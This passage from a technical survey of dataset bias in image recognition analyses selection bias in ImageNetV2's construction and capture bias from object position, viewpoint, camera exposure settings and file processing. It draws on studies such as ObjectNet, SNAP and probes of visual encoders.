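p_new(s) = n/(n+α+β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α+β)/(n+α+β) · p_Flickr(s)

The new set mixes images the builders wanted with images from the unfiltered pool. More votes per image reduce the pool's share, but no finite number of votes removes it.

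With α = β = 2 and ten votes, the weights are 10/14 = 0.71 for ImageNet and 4/14 = 0.29 for Flickr. The average true frequency is 0.6 in ImageNet and 0.5 in the Flickr pool, so the new set's average is 0.71 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.571 instead of the intended 0.6. The builders could not detect this gap from their own votes, which still average 0.6 because they chose the images to make the votes match. With 40 votes per image, the true average would rise to 0.591.

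### Measuring the frequencies again

Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers for every image in ImageNetV2 and for a sample of ImageNet. They admitted only workers with a good record on Mechanical Turk and mixed images from both sets in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. ImageNetV2 therefore went from two points above ImageNet to about four and a half points below it. Both frequencies probably rose because of the better workers and the different mix of images in the grids, but these changes should affect both sets alike.

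This also explains why Shirali and Hardt found that ImageNet most resembled the strictest version of ImageNetV2. The original votes put ImageNet's average selection frequency at 0.71, so the closest match should have been the version at 0.73. The result makes sense if ImageNet's images had passed a stricter filter than those votes suggested.

Because the new votes came from a different experiment, Engstrom and colleagues also looked for the effect in Recht and colleagues' original data, in three ways:

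- They repeated the matching with fewer votes per image. With ten votes the accuracy gap was about 12 points, and with five it was 14, as the mixture formula would lead one to expect.
- They matched images on five votes and used the remaining votes as an independent check. The votes used for matching overstated the true frequency by 2 to 3 points.
- They first removed the less popular candidates from the Flickr pool, using votes that played no part in the matching. This raised accuracy on the resulting test set by about 3 points, although the starting pool should not matter if the matching works.

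To estimate how much of the accuracy gap came from the mismatch, they reweighted ImageNetV2's images to match ImageNet's distribution of selection frequencies. Even 40 votes give a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency, so they also tried two corrections. The *jackknife* leaves out one vote at a time and uses the resulting changes in the estimate to extrapolate to an unlimited number of votes. The other method fits smooth curves to the true frequencies and to the accuracy at each frequency.

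| Estimate | Gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| Original | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweighted using 40 votes per image | 5.7 points |
| Reweighted, with jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
| Reweighted, with fitted curves | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

By the last estimate, the mismatch accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The slope, calculated at 1.13 before the correction, fell to 1.01 ± 0.09. This range includes slopes slightly below 1, so the corrected data no longer rule out a small loss from overfitting that grew over time.

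The remaining 3.6 points may also come partly from selection. Some workers accept more images than others regardless of content, and the correction does not account for this. Also, the workers who built ImageNet and those who voted years later both accepted the old images, whereas only the later group accepted the new ones. If the two groups' standards differed slightly, the old images meet both and should be a little easier.

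This work is good evidence that ImageNetV2 contains more images that people hesitate over. Shankar and colleagues' finding that trained people do equally well on both sets does not fit this easily, although glancing through a grid is a different task from choosing carefully among 1,000 classes. The models' accuracy is still 11.7 points lower on ImageNetV2, so the correction does not show that they are better than ImageNetV2 suggests. The correction explains the drop by showing that accuracy depends on how strictly people filter the images. The right level of strictness depends on the visual world the benchmark is meant to represent. A street camera, for example, will record many dogs that half of the workers would have rejected.

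### Images with several right answers

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) offers a later explanation, based on what the hard images contain. It examines photographs that show objects from several ImageNet classes, although top-1 accuracy accepts only one class as correct. If the new test set has more such photographs, models will lose points for naming an object that is really there.

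They used existing relabelings of both sets and found more than one valid label for about 16% of ImageNet's images and about 48% of ImageNetV2's. They then tested 315 models in three ways:

| How an answer counts as correct | Fall from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| It matches the single official label | 6 to 14 points |
| It matches any valid label | 0 to 11 points |
| The model's top guesses match all the valid labels, averaged over groups of images with the same number of labels | 0 to 6 points |

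When any valid label counted, 78 of the models lost less than one point. The last row is not directly comparable with the other two because it gives the few hundred images with five labels as much weight as the thousands with one.

The 16% and 48% come from two different relabeling projects, however, and Anzaku and colleagues carried out the one for ImageNetV2 themselves. If the ImageNetV2 labelers were more generous in listing valid labels, any guess was more likely to count as correct, and the gap would shrink even if the photographs in both sets were equally crowded. Shankar and colleagues had labeled 1,000 images from each set and found several valid labels in 30.0% of ImageNet's and 34.4% of ImageNetV2's, a difference much too small to explain an 11-point fall in accuracy. Anzaku and colleagues acknowledge that the relabeling method may account for differences between these estimates,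 but still conclude that models do as well or better on ImageNetV2. Their own results do not support this, because most models still lost a point or more when any valid label counted.

Workers may also accept crowded photographs less often, in which case this explanation and the one based on noisy votes partly apply to the same images.

Models may also overfit to the way a benchmark was labelled. *Are we done with ImageNet?* describes a more careful relabelling of ImageNet's validation set, on which the gains of recent models were substantially smaller than on the original labels. This suggests that newer models had partly learned patterns specific to ImageNet's labelling procedure, such as which photographs of computers are labelled "laptop" and which "notebook". ImageNetV2 could not have revealed this, because Recht and colleagues copied the labelling procedure too. The slope they found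 is therefore evidence only against overfitting to particular images.

### The advice of 2011 today

To reduce selection bias, Torralba and Efros preferred collecting images automatically to choosing them by hand. They thought that using several search engines in several countries would help somewhat, and that it might be better still to start with a large collection of unlabelled images and have a crowd label them.

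"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" recommends collecting images from several search engines and cites ImageNet as an example. Using several engines did not prevent the narrowing that Shirali and Hardt describe, because it widens the pool of candidate images but the same kind of worker still looks through them and chooses which to keep.

Starting from unlabelled images introduces less selection bias, provided that people label all of them. Workers asked to accept or reject each image may remove unclear ones, which would stay in the dataset if the workers were asked what each image shows. VOC's annotators started from a random sample of their pool but still discarded images they could not label with confidence. Shirali and Hardt recommend selecting images by a short description instead, which keeps the variety but relies on captions that may be wrong. Checking those labels by eye and discarding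 doubtful images would reintroduce filtering by sight.

A benchmark's builders can avoid this by keeping the doubtful images and publishing every vote. Because Recht and colleagues published their votes, others could find the flaw in their matching. Builders who want to match two sets also need to set aside some votes that they don't use to choose images, since the votes used for matching will agree even if the images differ.

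Automatic collection has changed most since 2011, when it meant taking what a search engine returned. Builders of web-scale collections now usually also score each image with a model. LAION's builders used CLIP, so a test set drawn from LAION will contain few images that CLIP could not match to their captions, and it will probably overstate the accuracy of CLIP and of models that make similar mistakes. Zeng and colleagues suspect that DataComp's filters favoured images resembling ImageNet's.

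## Capture bias in the scene: position, viewpoint and background

Selection bias acts on pictures that already exist. *Capture bias* enters earlier, when a photographer decides where to stand, how to place the object and what to leave in the background. The best-known result, as Torralba and Efros note, is that the object is almost always in the centre of the image. They found another by searching Google Images for "mug", which returned mugs that almost all had the handle on the right. (The camera and its settings also leave traces in an image, however the photographer arranges the scene.)

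A mug's handle appears on the left or right depending only on where the viewer stands, so a robot clearing tables will see both about equally often. Suppose that 95% of the mugs in each of six web datasets have the handle on the right, and that a model trained on one of them recognises 90% of right-handled mugs and 50% of left-handled ones. It will score 88% on its own test set and on each of the other five datasets, but it will recognise only 70% of the mugs on the tables. Neither the cross-dataset test nor dataset classification would reveal this bias, because all six datasets share it. To find a bias that all photographers share, researchers have to take pictures differently or alter existing ones.

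### How centred ImageNet is

*Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) used annotators' bounding boxes to measure how close objects are to the centre of ImageNet's validation images. An object's centre score is 1 minus the distance from the middle of its box to the middle of the image, along whichever axis that distance is larger. Its size score is the share of the image that the box covers. Most classes had high centre scores, with toyshops scoring highest and volleyballs lowest. The boxes covered about half the image on average, and hardly any objects were in the corners.

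To see whether this matters, they cut the objects out along their boxes, filled the holes with software that invents plausible background, and pasted the objects back at three sizes. An object went either in the centre or in the top right corner, on its own background or on one from another class. ResNet-50, which scores 76.1% on the unaltered images, gave these results:

| Share of the image that the object fills | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
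|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 1/16 | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Moving the object into the corner lowered this network's score by at most 6 points. Changing the background lowered it by 18 to 30 points, and shrinking the object from a quarter of the image to a sixteenth lowered it by at least 27. Some of the loss from shrinking must come from lost detail, which would make the object harder for any viewer to recognise. The pasted rectangles also have visible edges, which real scenes don't. Even so, centring the object, the best-known capture bias, did much less harm here than filling the frame with it or photographing it in its usual surroundings.

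### Capture or selection?

ImageNet's objects may be centred because photographers centre them, or because the workers who checked the images tended not to select those where the object was small and off to one side. Fatima and colleagues attribute the centring to photographers' aesthetic preferences, but they measured only the finished dataset, which would look the same under either explanation.

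The effects of photographers' framing and annotators' selection are separable in principle. Suppose 40% of the dogs recorded by a household robot's camera are near the centre of the frame, compared with 70% of the dogs in web photographs, because photographers aim at their dogs. Suppose annotators then accept 90% of the centred pictures and 45% of the others.

| Stage | Dogs near the centre | Odds of being near the centre | Change in odds |
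|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot sees | 40% | 0.67 | |
| Photographs on the web | 70% | 2.33 | × 3.5 |
| Photographs the annotators keep | 82% | 4.67 | × 2 |

Capture multiplied the odds by 3.5, and selection then doubled them. If the visual world is defined as the photographs on the web, only the doubling counts as bias, because photographers' habits are then part of what the dataset is meant to represent.

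Measuring how much position bias comes from selection requires the rejected images, because the test compares object positions before and after annotators choose images. The pool of Flickr candidates for ImageNetV2 would allow this if someone drew boxes around the objects. Measuring how much comes from capture is harder because it requires images that nobody framed, such as footage from a robot.

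Dataset builders can undo selection bias by keeping images they would have discarded, but the images needed to correct capture bias may not exist, in which case someone has to take them.

### ObjectNet: photographs taken to instruction

In 2019 Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, did this for household objects. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph things in their own homes, and for each photograph they chose at random

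- one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom),
- one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side, or at 45 degrees),
- one of 50 rotations of the object.

Each worker picked an object from a list of ten, each described in a few words. The list had no example pictures, because they might have steered workers towards one kind of chair or teapot. The worker's phone then showed a box turning into the required position, with its faces labelled, for example, as the front and top of a chair. The worker posed the object, lined it up with the box on the screen and took the picture. Workers matched the required rotations to within about 20 degrees.

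The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues discarded about 48% of them. In 23% of cases, workers had photographed a picture on a screen rather than a real object. Another 20% came from places where many workers shared the same rooms. Reviewers were told to reject only clear violations, so that the set would not lean towards pictures that are easy for humans. This left 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

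ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms forbid using its images to adjust any model. Each image has a one-pixel red border so that a reverse image search can show whether it has ended up in training data.

### The size of the drop

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to two networks of 2018, on the 113 common classes. They report a "40-45% drop in performance" from ImageNet's images of the same classes. These must be percentage points, as later scores by Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, make clear:

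| Model | ImageNet, all classes | ObjectNet | Loss in points | Percent drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 14.2% | 41.9 | 75% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 28.3% | 43.1 | 60% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 36.2% | 39.6 | 52% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 30.9% | 44.9 | 59% |

Every network loses nearly the same number of percentage points, but the relative drop ranges from 52% to 75%. Humans did far better, naming the objects correctly about 95% of the time in a preliminary check by Barbu and colleagues with seven annotators.

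The contribution of each control to the loss is less certain than the original analysis suggests. For ResNet-152, Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms from best to worst within each class, then averaged the results at each rank over all classes. They did the same for viewpoints and rotations. The gap between the best and worst ranks was 15 points for rooms, 15 for viewpoints and 20 for rotations. They reason that a model unaffected by these factors would have shown no gap.

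But ranking rooms or viewpoints by accuracy creates a gap between best and worst even when they have no effect. ObjectNet has about 160 photographs per class, or 40 per room. If a model's true accuracy on a class were 29% in every room, the average for ResNet-152, chance alone would put its best room about 15 points above its worst. The gap across three viewpoints would be about 10 points. Chance matters less in classes that a model nearly always or nearly never gets right, but a large part of the reported gaps could still be noise. Ranking the settings on half of the photographs and measuring accuracy on the other half would remove this effect.

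The three gaps are not shares of the 40 to 45 points either, because each runs from the worst conditions to the best, and the average photograph lies in between. Barbu and colleagues say that keeping only the better conditions mostly restores the accuracy seen on ImageNet. But even if the gaps added up to 50 points, keeping only the best conditions might recover only about 25.

A retraining experiment in the ObjectNet paper is better evidence that its photographs differ deeply from ImageNet's. The paper made one exception to its rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on the dataset's images. Accuracy on the classes shared with ImageNet rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per class, and to only 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, eight images per class had typically added about 37 points. A model can learn a new dataset's biases from a few examples,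 but ObjectNet was designed to have few biases.

ObjectNet retains the best-known capture bias, the tendency for objects to appear in the centre of the image. Its objects are also mostly in full view, perhaps because the workers who photographed them lined them up with a shape on the screen. Taesiri and colleagues divided ObjectNet images into nine overlapping regions and tested ResNet-50 at several zoom levels in each. Accuracy was about 23 points higher in the central region than in the worst outer one, compared with a gap of 1 to 5 points on ImageNet. One reviewer of the ObjectNet paper, published at NeurIPS 2019, also objected that the dataset controls neither clutter nor occlusion, and that the odd rotations had led to objects in unnatural positions or held in somebody's hand.

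A home robot will meet most chairs upright and most teapots in kitchens, whereas ObjectNet makes an upturned teapot in a bedroom as likely as any other combination. By the definition of dataset bias used here, ObjectNet is therefore also biased relative to the robot's world, in the opposite direction from web photographs. Its random placement removes the clues that let a model guess an object from its surroundings, so a low score shows that the model depended on those clues. The score probably underestimates accuracy in an ordinary home.

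### Showing the model only the object

Barbu and colleagues gave the networks whole photographs, which often contain other things. Borji, in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), drew boxes around the target objects and gave the networks only what was inside. This raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points over whole photographs in Borji's own tests, but by only 10 to 15 points over the figures published in 2019, which is roughly a quarter to a third of the loss. This difference shows that details of the testing code matter a good deal on ObjectNet. Another sign of this is that Taesiri and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored higher than the deeper ResNet-152 had in 2019.

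Cropping to a box removes the background and any rival objects, and also centres and enlarges the target. Borji's result therefore can't separate the harm done by the unusual rooms from the harm done by small objects or clutter, but it does limit how much of the loss they can explain together. Most of the loss remained when the images showed little except the object, so the likely causes of the remainder are rotation, viewpoint and unfamiliar kinds of object.

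### How models caught up

By 2019, the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet had stayed about the same through six years of better networks, and Barbu and colleagues suspected that closing it would take larger changes in network design. The gap has since closed on the 113 classes the two datasets share, where *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's image encoder scores 88.2%, compared with 85.4% on ImageNet. Google's SigLIP 2 scores 88.0% on the shared classes, and both results are among the highest published. Researchers tune their models on ImageNet, so the shared classes are the ones they know best. Bolya and colleagues therefore also tested all 313 ObjectNet classes, on which Perception Encoder scored 79.0% and SigLIP 2 scored 78.1%.

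Broader training data accounts for most of the improvement on ObjectNet. In Taesiri and colleagues' tests, CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, scores 75.0% on ImageNet and 66.3% on ObjectNet. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, matches CLIP on ImageNet but scores 30 points lower on ObjectNet. Newer network designs were not enough by themselves. The ViT-B/32 in the table above is a transformer, like CLIP's image encoder, but it did worse than ResNet-50 when trained on ImageNet. Captions are not necessary either. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network trained on images alone that scores 13 points higher on ObjectNet than its predecessor and comes close behind Perception Encoder.

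Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion image-text pairs. Web photos still reflect photographers' habits, but among billions of pictures even a rare view of a teapot appears many times. Model size also helped. Versions whose image encoders had 0.1, 0.3 and 1.9 billion parameters scored 71.9%, 84.7% and 88.2%, though the larger ones also received higher-resolution images. Further training on 22 million captioned videos added about one percentage point.

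Models that score high on ObjectNet can still rely on context. *Stranger Things* (2026) measures how much worse a classifier does when an object appears without its typical neighbours. With a linear probe, the gap was 19.3 points for the first DINO, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3, so it grew with the training data. More data includes rare views of an object, but also more examples of objects with their typical neighbours, such as forks beside plates.

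### Objects away from the centre

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how position, which ObjectNet leaves uncontrolled, affects CLIP and related models. It uses 418 photographs from What'sUp, a set of pictures of a small object on, under or beside a table or chair. The small object is near the middle of the image in the 105 "on" pictures and further out in the other 313. The models had to choose what each picture contained: the small object, the furniture, both (always the correct answer), or something else.

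| Model | Object near the centre | Object off-centre | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 17.5 |
| SigLIP | 97.1% | 69.6% | 27.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 55.2 |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 89.5% | 33.5% | 56.0 |

All 17 models did worse off-centre, with drops of 17.5 to 56 points. OpenCLIP's 10.5% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often chose a wrong option such as the furniture alone.

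These photographs differ in more than position, because a cup under a chair may also be smaller or darker than one on top of it. Chew and colleagues therefore built GRID, which places one small picture of an object on a textured background, always at the same size, in either the middle or the outer ring of a 7 × 7 grid. Four CLIP models averaged 25.5% accuracy in the centre and 22.1% in the outer ring, a gap of 3.5 points, compared with 36 points for the same models on What'sUp. So position alone accounts for a small part of the larger gap, unless it matters mainly when two objects compete within an image, which GRID does not test. Accuracy on GRID was also low everywhere, which leaves less room for a gap.

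Chew and colleagues trace the bias towards the centre to the last step of the encoder. These models cut an image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each. In many of them, an extra list, the *class token*, gathers information from all the patches and becomes the embedding. When Chew and colleagues broke embeddings down into words, "dog" had a clear weight for a dog in the middle of a table but was missing for a dog at the edge. The class token put most of its weight on the centre, so the pooling step lost information about objects further out that other tokens still held. This fits the examples they show, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because models without a class token have the bias too. They do not test why the pooling favours the centre, though a training set full of centred photographs is a likely cause.

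They tried two remedies that need no retraining. One uses a separate detector to find the objects and draws red boxes around them. On What'sUp this raised off-centre accuracy by 7.7 points on average, though the effect ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 40, and on GRID it made matters worse. The other changes how the class token mixes its sources. If A₀ⱼ is the weight it gives patch j, and A₀₀ the weight it gives itself, the method sets A₀₀ to zero and rescales the rest:

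new weight of patch j = A₀ⱼ / (A₀₁ + A₀₂ + … + A₀ₙ)

The method gives the model a better view of the whole image but does little to reduce its preference for the centre. Accuracy on off-centre objects rose by 8.9 points on average across four models. Accuracy on centred objects also rose, so the gap between the two fell only from about 36 points to 32 on What'sUp and hardly changed on GRID. The formula preserves the ratios between patch weights, so a central patch with ten times the weight of an outer one keeps that advantage.

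### Flips, jitter and crops

Torralba and Efros proposed reducing capture bias by flipping training images left to right, jittering them with small shifts and distortions, and cropping them automatically. All three techniques became routine, but early results were disappointing. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss found that networks could change their answers when an object moved or changed size slightly, even after training on shifted and rescaled images. They attributed this to the networks' design, which discards some of the positions it computes without the smoothing that signal theory requires, so a small shift changes which values remain.

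How well an alteration corrects capture bias depends on whether it can produce the missing images. Flipping a picture of a mug with its handle on the right gives one with its handle on the left, which removes that bias completely, but Torralba and Efros warned that flipping also reverses any text. Perception Encoder was trained with flips, and Bolya and colleagues found that it had learned to recognise mirrored text. Mirroring the images lowered its score at matching images to captions that depend on written text by 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 for SigLIP 2. Crops can move an object off-centre or make it larger, but no flip or crop of a mug photographed from the side will show it from above or in a different room.

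Heavy cropping, changes of brightness and colour, and flips together added 2.4 points on ObjectNet for Perception Encoder, a useful gain against a gap that was once 40 points. Fatima and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained with extra image alterations. The altered-image network did better on objects over their own background, both in the centre and in the corner. For objects in the corner over another class's background, it did worse at every size, scoring 36.4% against the ordinary network's 46.6% at the largest. The extra alterations had improved the network on familiar scenes but left it more dependent on them. Pasting cut-out objects into new scenes during training targets that dependence directly, and in *Stranger Things* such methods reduced DINOv3's gap from 23.9 points to between 6.0 and 9.2.

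All of these change the model but not the benchmark. On a test set of centred, right-handled mugs, a model that has learned about left-handled mugs will score almost the same as one that has not. Altered test images, like those of Fatima and colleagues or GRID, are cheap and isolate one factor at a time, but they look artificial. Controlled photography costs more. Barbu and colleagues give figures of 1.5 minutes a photograph and 10 dollars an hour, which puts the workers' pay for ObjectNet at about 24,000 dollars, half of it for photographs that were discarded. The method is also limited to things that people own and can safely pick up, which excludes beds, fire alarms, pets and everything outdoors.

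Paying for new photographs gave ObjectNet unusual views and a record of each image's room, viewpoint and intended rotation. Its builders also set the probability of each. Someone who knows how often a robot will meet each combination can therefore reweight the scores to match. This is the correction by 1/s, which is rarely possible with web photographs because nobody knows how the photographers chose their shots.

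## Capture bias in the camera and the file

Photographers don't usually record where they chose to stand, but a digital camera records its settings in the image file, in a block of data called *Exif*. Tommasi and colleagues used "capture bias" to cover both these settings and framing. Later work has added lighting, the make of camera, and any later compression and resizing of the file. Most of these factors barely change how a picture looks to a person, but they can change a model's score by a large amount.

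### Shutter speed, aperture and ISO

Three settings control how bright a photograph comes out. *Shutter speed* is how long the sensor collects light, *aperture* is the size of the opening in the lens, and *ISO* is the sensor's sensitivity to light. Photographers give aperture as an F-number N, the focal length of the lens divided by the width of the opening, so a higher number means a smaller opening. The *exposure value* (EV) combines all three, with the shutter time t in seconds:

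EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

With an F-number of 8, a shutter time of 1/125 of a second and ISO 100, EV is log₂(64 × 125), or about 13. With an F-number of 16, the same shutter time and ISO 400, it is about 15 − 2, which is also 13. In the same light, the two photographs are equally bright, but the second has more grain and more of the scene in focus. Raising EV by one halves the brightness, a change photographers call a *stop*.

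Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, looked for these settings in 13 widely used datasets, from VOC 2007 to web collections such as LAION-400M. The datasets list 1.3 billion images, of which 980 million could still be downloaded. All three settings were available for 44.7 million images, or 3.3% of those listed. The share was 61.6% for a 15-million-image part of YFCC and 41.8% for COCO, but 3.8% for ImageNet and 1.4% for LAION-400M.

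Among the images with data, a few values dominate: F-numbers of 2.8, 4, 5.6 and 8, ISO 100, 200 and 400, and shutter times of 1/125, 1/60 and 1/30 of a second. The camera was on automatic for 72% of these images and on manual for 26%. Automatic includes modes in which the photographer sets one value and the camera sets the rest. Since automatic modes aim for a normal brightness, Kotseruba and Tsotsos infer that most of the images are well exposed. The exposure values suggest well-lit rooms and daylight.

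The survey also has a selection bias. People who upload original files to Flickr keep their camera data, while many websites strip it out, so the 3.3% may over-represent keen photographers. If so, the share of images taken in automatic mode is probably higher in the datasets as a whole.

### 37,558 photographs of 100 scenes

To test how this narrow range of settings affects models, Kotseruba and Tsotsos built SNAP, a test set that covers the settings evenly. Using a Canon camera on a tripod in a blacked-out room, they photographed objects on a grey cloth under two levels of light, similar to an overcast day and twilight. The objects belonged to ten classes found in both ImageNet and COCO, such as cups, ties and laptops. Each of the 100 scenes held two to five objects of one class, and they photographed it with every combination of the camera's settings at one-stop intervals. After they discarded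 pictures that were almost entirely black or white, 37,558 remained.

The researchers grouped the pictures by how far their exposure was from the one the camera's automatic mode would have chosen. An offset of −1 means half as much light as the automatic exposure, and +1 means twice as much. They tested 52 models: 23 image classifiers, 16 object detectors and 13 vision-language models.

Only two of the classifiers, both trained on captioned images, did about as well on SNAP as on ImageNet. The others lost 10 to 50% (probably percentage points). But much of this loss comes from very dark and very bright pictures. Within two stops of the ideal exposure, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy, as expected with plain backgrounds and objects in ordinary poses. Outside that range every classifier did worse, especially on dark pictures. The object detectors also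 did worse at both extremes, but especially on bright pictures.

Training on more varied images helped here, as it did on ObjectNet. Every classifier that scored above 80% on SNAP had at least 200 million parameters and was trained on at least 400 million images. One of them, trained on two billion images from LAION, still recognised over 70% of the objects in pictures five stops too dark, which look nearly black.

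SNAP's even coverage is unnatural, as are ObjectNet's upturned teapots. Hardly anyone keeps a photograph that is five stops too dark, so the average result over all of SNAP is a poor guide to performance on ordinary photographs. That average is more relevant to a camera with fixed settings, which can't adjust to the light.

### Pictures that look the same

Many of SNAP's pictures show the same scene at the same exposure but were taken with different camera settings. A person can barely tell these pictures apart, so a model should give the same answer for all of them. To measure how often models do not, Kotseruba and Tsotsos divided the standard deviation of a model's score by the mean score for each set of matching pictures. They call the share of sets in which this ratio was above 1 *parameter sensitivity*. It was close to 10% for the five best classifiers and over 20% for some of the others.

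These figures probably understate the problem. A classifier's answer to one picture is either right (1) or wrong (0). If it is right on a share p of the pictures in a set, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

ratio = √((1 − p) / p)

This is above 1 only if p is below one half. The measure therefore includes a set where the model gets three out of ten pictures right but excludes one where it gets seven out of ten right, although the answers are equally inconsistent.

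### People and models on the same pictures

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also showed 8,600 of the pictures to 43 people and asked them, as they had asked the vision-language models, what kind of object each picture contained and how many there were. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a mask that cut off further processing in the brain.

| | All exposures | Well-exposed pictures |
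|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 74% | 78% |
| VILA1.5-7B | 68% | 77% |

The models beat people over the whole set but did worse than them on well-exposed pictures. People did no better than guessing on the darkest pictures, which looked black on the monitor. A model works directly on the pixel values, so it can use differences too faint for people to see. On overexposed pictures, people did better than nearly all the models. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of exposures in the test, just as it depended on the mix of clear and hidden cars in the opening section.

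People would probably have scored higher with more time to look at the pictures, especially on counting. The models were small open ones from 2024, and answers that did not follow the requested format counted as wrong. The gap on well-exposed pictures therefore does not show how today's best models compare with people.

### Phones from before 2009

Most classifiers trained on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of SNAP's mobile phones and often misclassified them as iPods. Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute this to the age of ImageNet's photographs, most of which date from before 2009. The phone class is full of flip phones and phones with keyboards, while the iPod class contains many iPhones, which look more like modern phones.

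They found this while surveying capture conditions, but by the definitions used here it is mostly selection bias. Capture bias comes from how a picture is taken, whereas pictures from 2008 lack phones from 2020 because those phones did not exist yet. In the filter equation, a photograph of such a phone has an inclusion probability of zero, so reweighting ImageNet's images cannot make up for its absence. The old cameras are an unlikely cause, because one camera took all of SNAP's pictures and the models had less trouble with the other classes. Label bias also contributes, since a model trained on iPhones labelled as iPods learns to call a flat touchscreen device an iPod.

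Whether this counts as bias depends on which visual world the dataset is meant to represent. ImageNet's phone images may have been a fair sample of those on the web when they were collected, but they became unrepresentative as phones changed.

### Traces of the camera in an embedding

SNAP shows that camera settings affect models' answers. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an image's embedding contains information about how the image was taken and processed. They trained linear probes on the frozen embeddings of 47 encoders: 24 trained on images with captions, like CLIP, 11 on labelled images, and 12 on images alone, like DINOv2.

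Ramos and colleagues re-saved, sharpened or resized each ImageNet photograph in one of several ways picked at random, and the probe had to identify which. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail, and its quality setting controls how much. They used only mild compression, with quality settings between 75 and 95.

| What the probe had to name | Options | Guessing | Accuracy of the probe |
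|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG settings | 6 | 17% | over 80% for the best caption-trained encoders |
| Amount of sharpening | 3 | 33% | over 80% for the best caption-trained encoders |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33% | over 80% for the best caption-trained encoders |
| Camera make | 9 | 11% | over 20% for every caption-trained encoder, over 30% for some |

To test whether a probe could identify camera make, the study used Flickr photographs with Exif data. People photograph different things with different cameras, so a probe might guess the make from the subject. To prevent this, the revised version of the study blanks out the central 95% of every image, leaving only a thin border, and no photographer appears in both the training and the test images. Accuracy is then modest but well above chance. Encoders trained on images alone generally contained the least information about image processing.

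To test whether these traces matter, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Encoders then had to match each photograph to its partner by the similarity of their embeddings. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. Some encoders fell from nearly perfect to finding fewer than 85% of the partners. Their embeddings of two different scenes from the same type of camera could be more similar than their embeddings of the same scene from both types.

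### Five ways to combine processing and class

The effect on a classification score depends on how processing lines up with the labels. Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by its nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar embeddings, and compared five set-ups:

1. In *all-same*, the baseline, every training image has the same processing as the test image.
2. In *all-diff*, every training image has the same processing as the others, but the test image has a different one.
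3. In *pos-same*, only the training images of the correct class share the test image's processing.
4. In *neg-same*, only the training images of the wrong classes share it.
5. In *uniform*, each training image gets its processing at random.

An invented example shows why the results differ. Suppose similarity depends mostly on content, but two images with the same processing gain 0.05. By content alone, one test photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.70 to its closest dog and 0.72 to its closest wolf, and a second has 0.74 and 0.71.

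| Set-up | First photograph: dog, wolf | Second photograph: dog, wolf | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.76 | 1 of 2 |
| All-diff | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.74, 0.71 | 1 of 2 |
| Pos-same | 0.75, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.71 | 2 of 2 |
| Neg-same | 0.70, 0.77 | 0.74, 0.76 | 0 of 2 |

A bonus that applies to every training image, or to none, leaves the order unchanged. A bonus that applies only to dogs raises the score to 100%, and one that applies only to wolves lowers it to zero. With random processing, some images in both classes get the bonus, so the score stays near the baseline. The encoder is equally good at telling dogs from wolves in all four rows.

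The real encoders behaved this way. Accuracy was slightly below the baseline in the all-diff and uniform settings, while in the pos-same and neg-same settings it changed considerably for some encoders, most of all with JPEG compression. Sharpening and resizing mattered less, and the interpolation method hardly mattered. Encoders trained with captions were the most sensitive, and those trained on images alone were the least.

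Ramos and colleagues suspect that encoders trained on images alone hold less information about image processing than caption-trained encoders because their training heavily alters colour and adds blur, which teaches them to ignore such changes. When the researchers trained a small CLIP-style model with these alterations, its embeddings held much less information about processing and its classifications depended less on it. This cannot be the whole explanation, since SigLIP was trained without them and still holds less information about JPEG settings than other caption-trained encoders.

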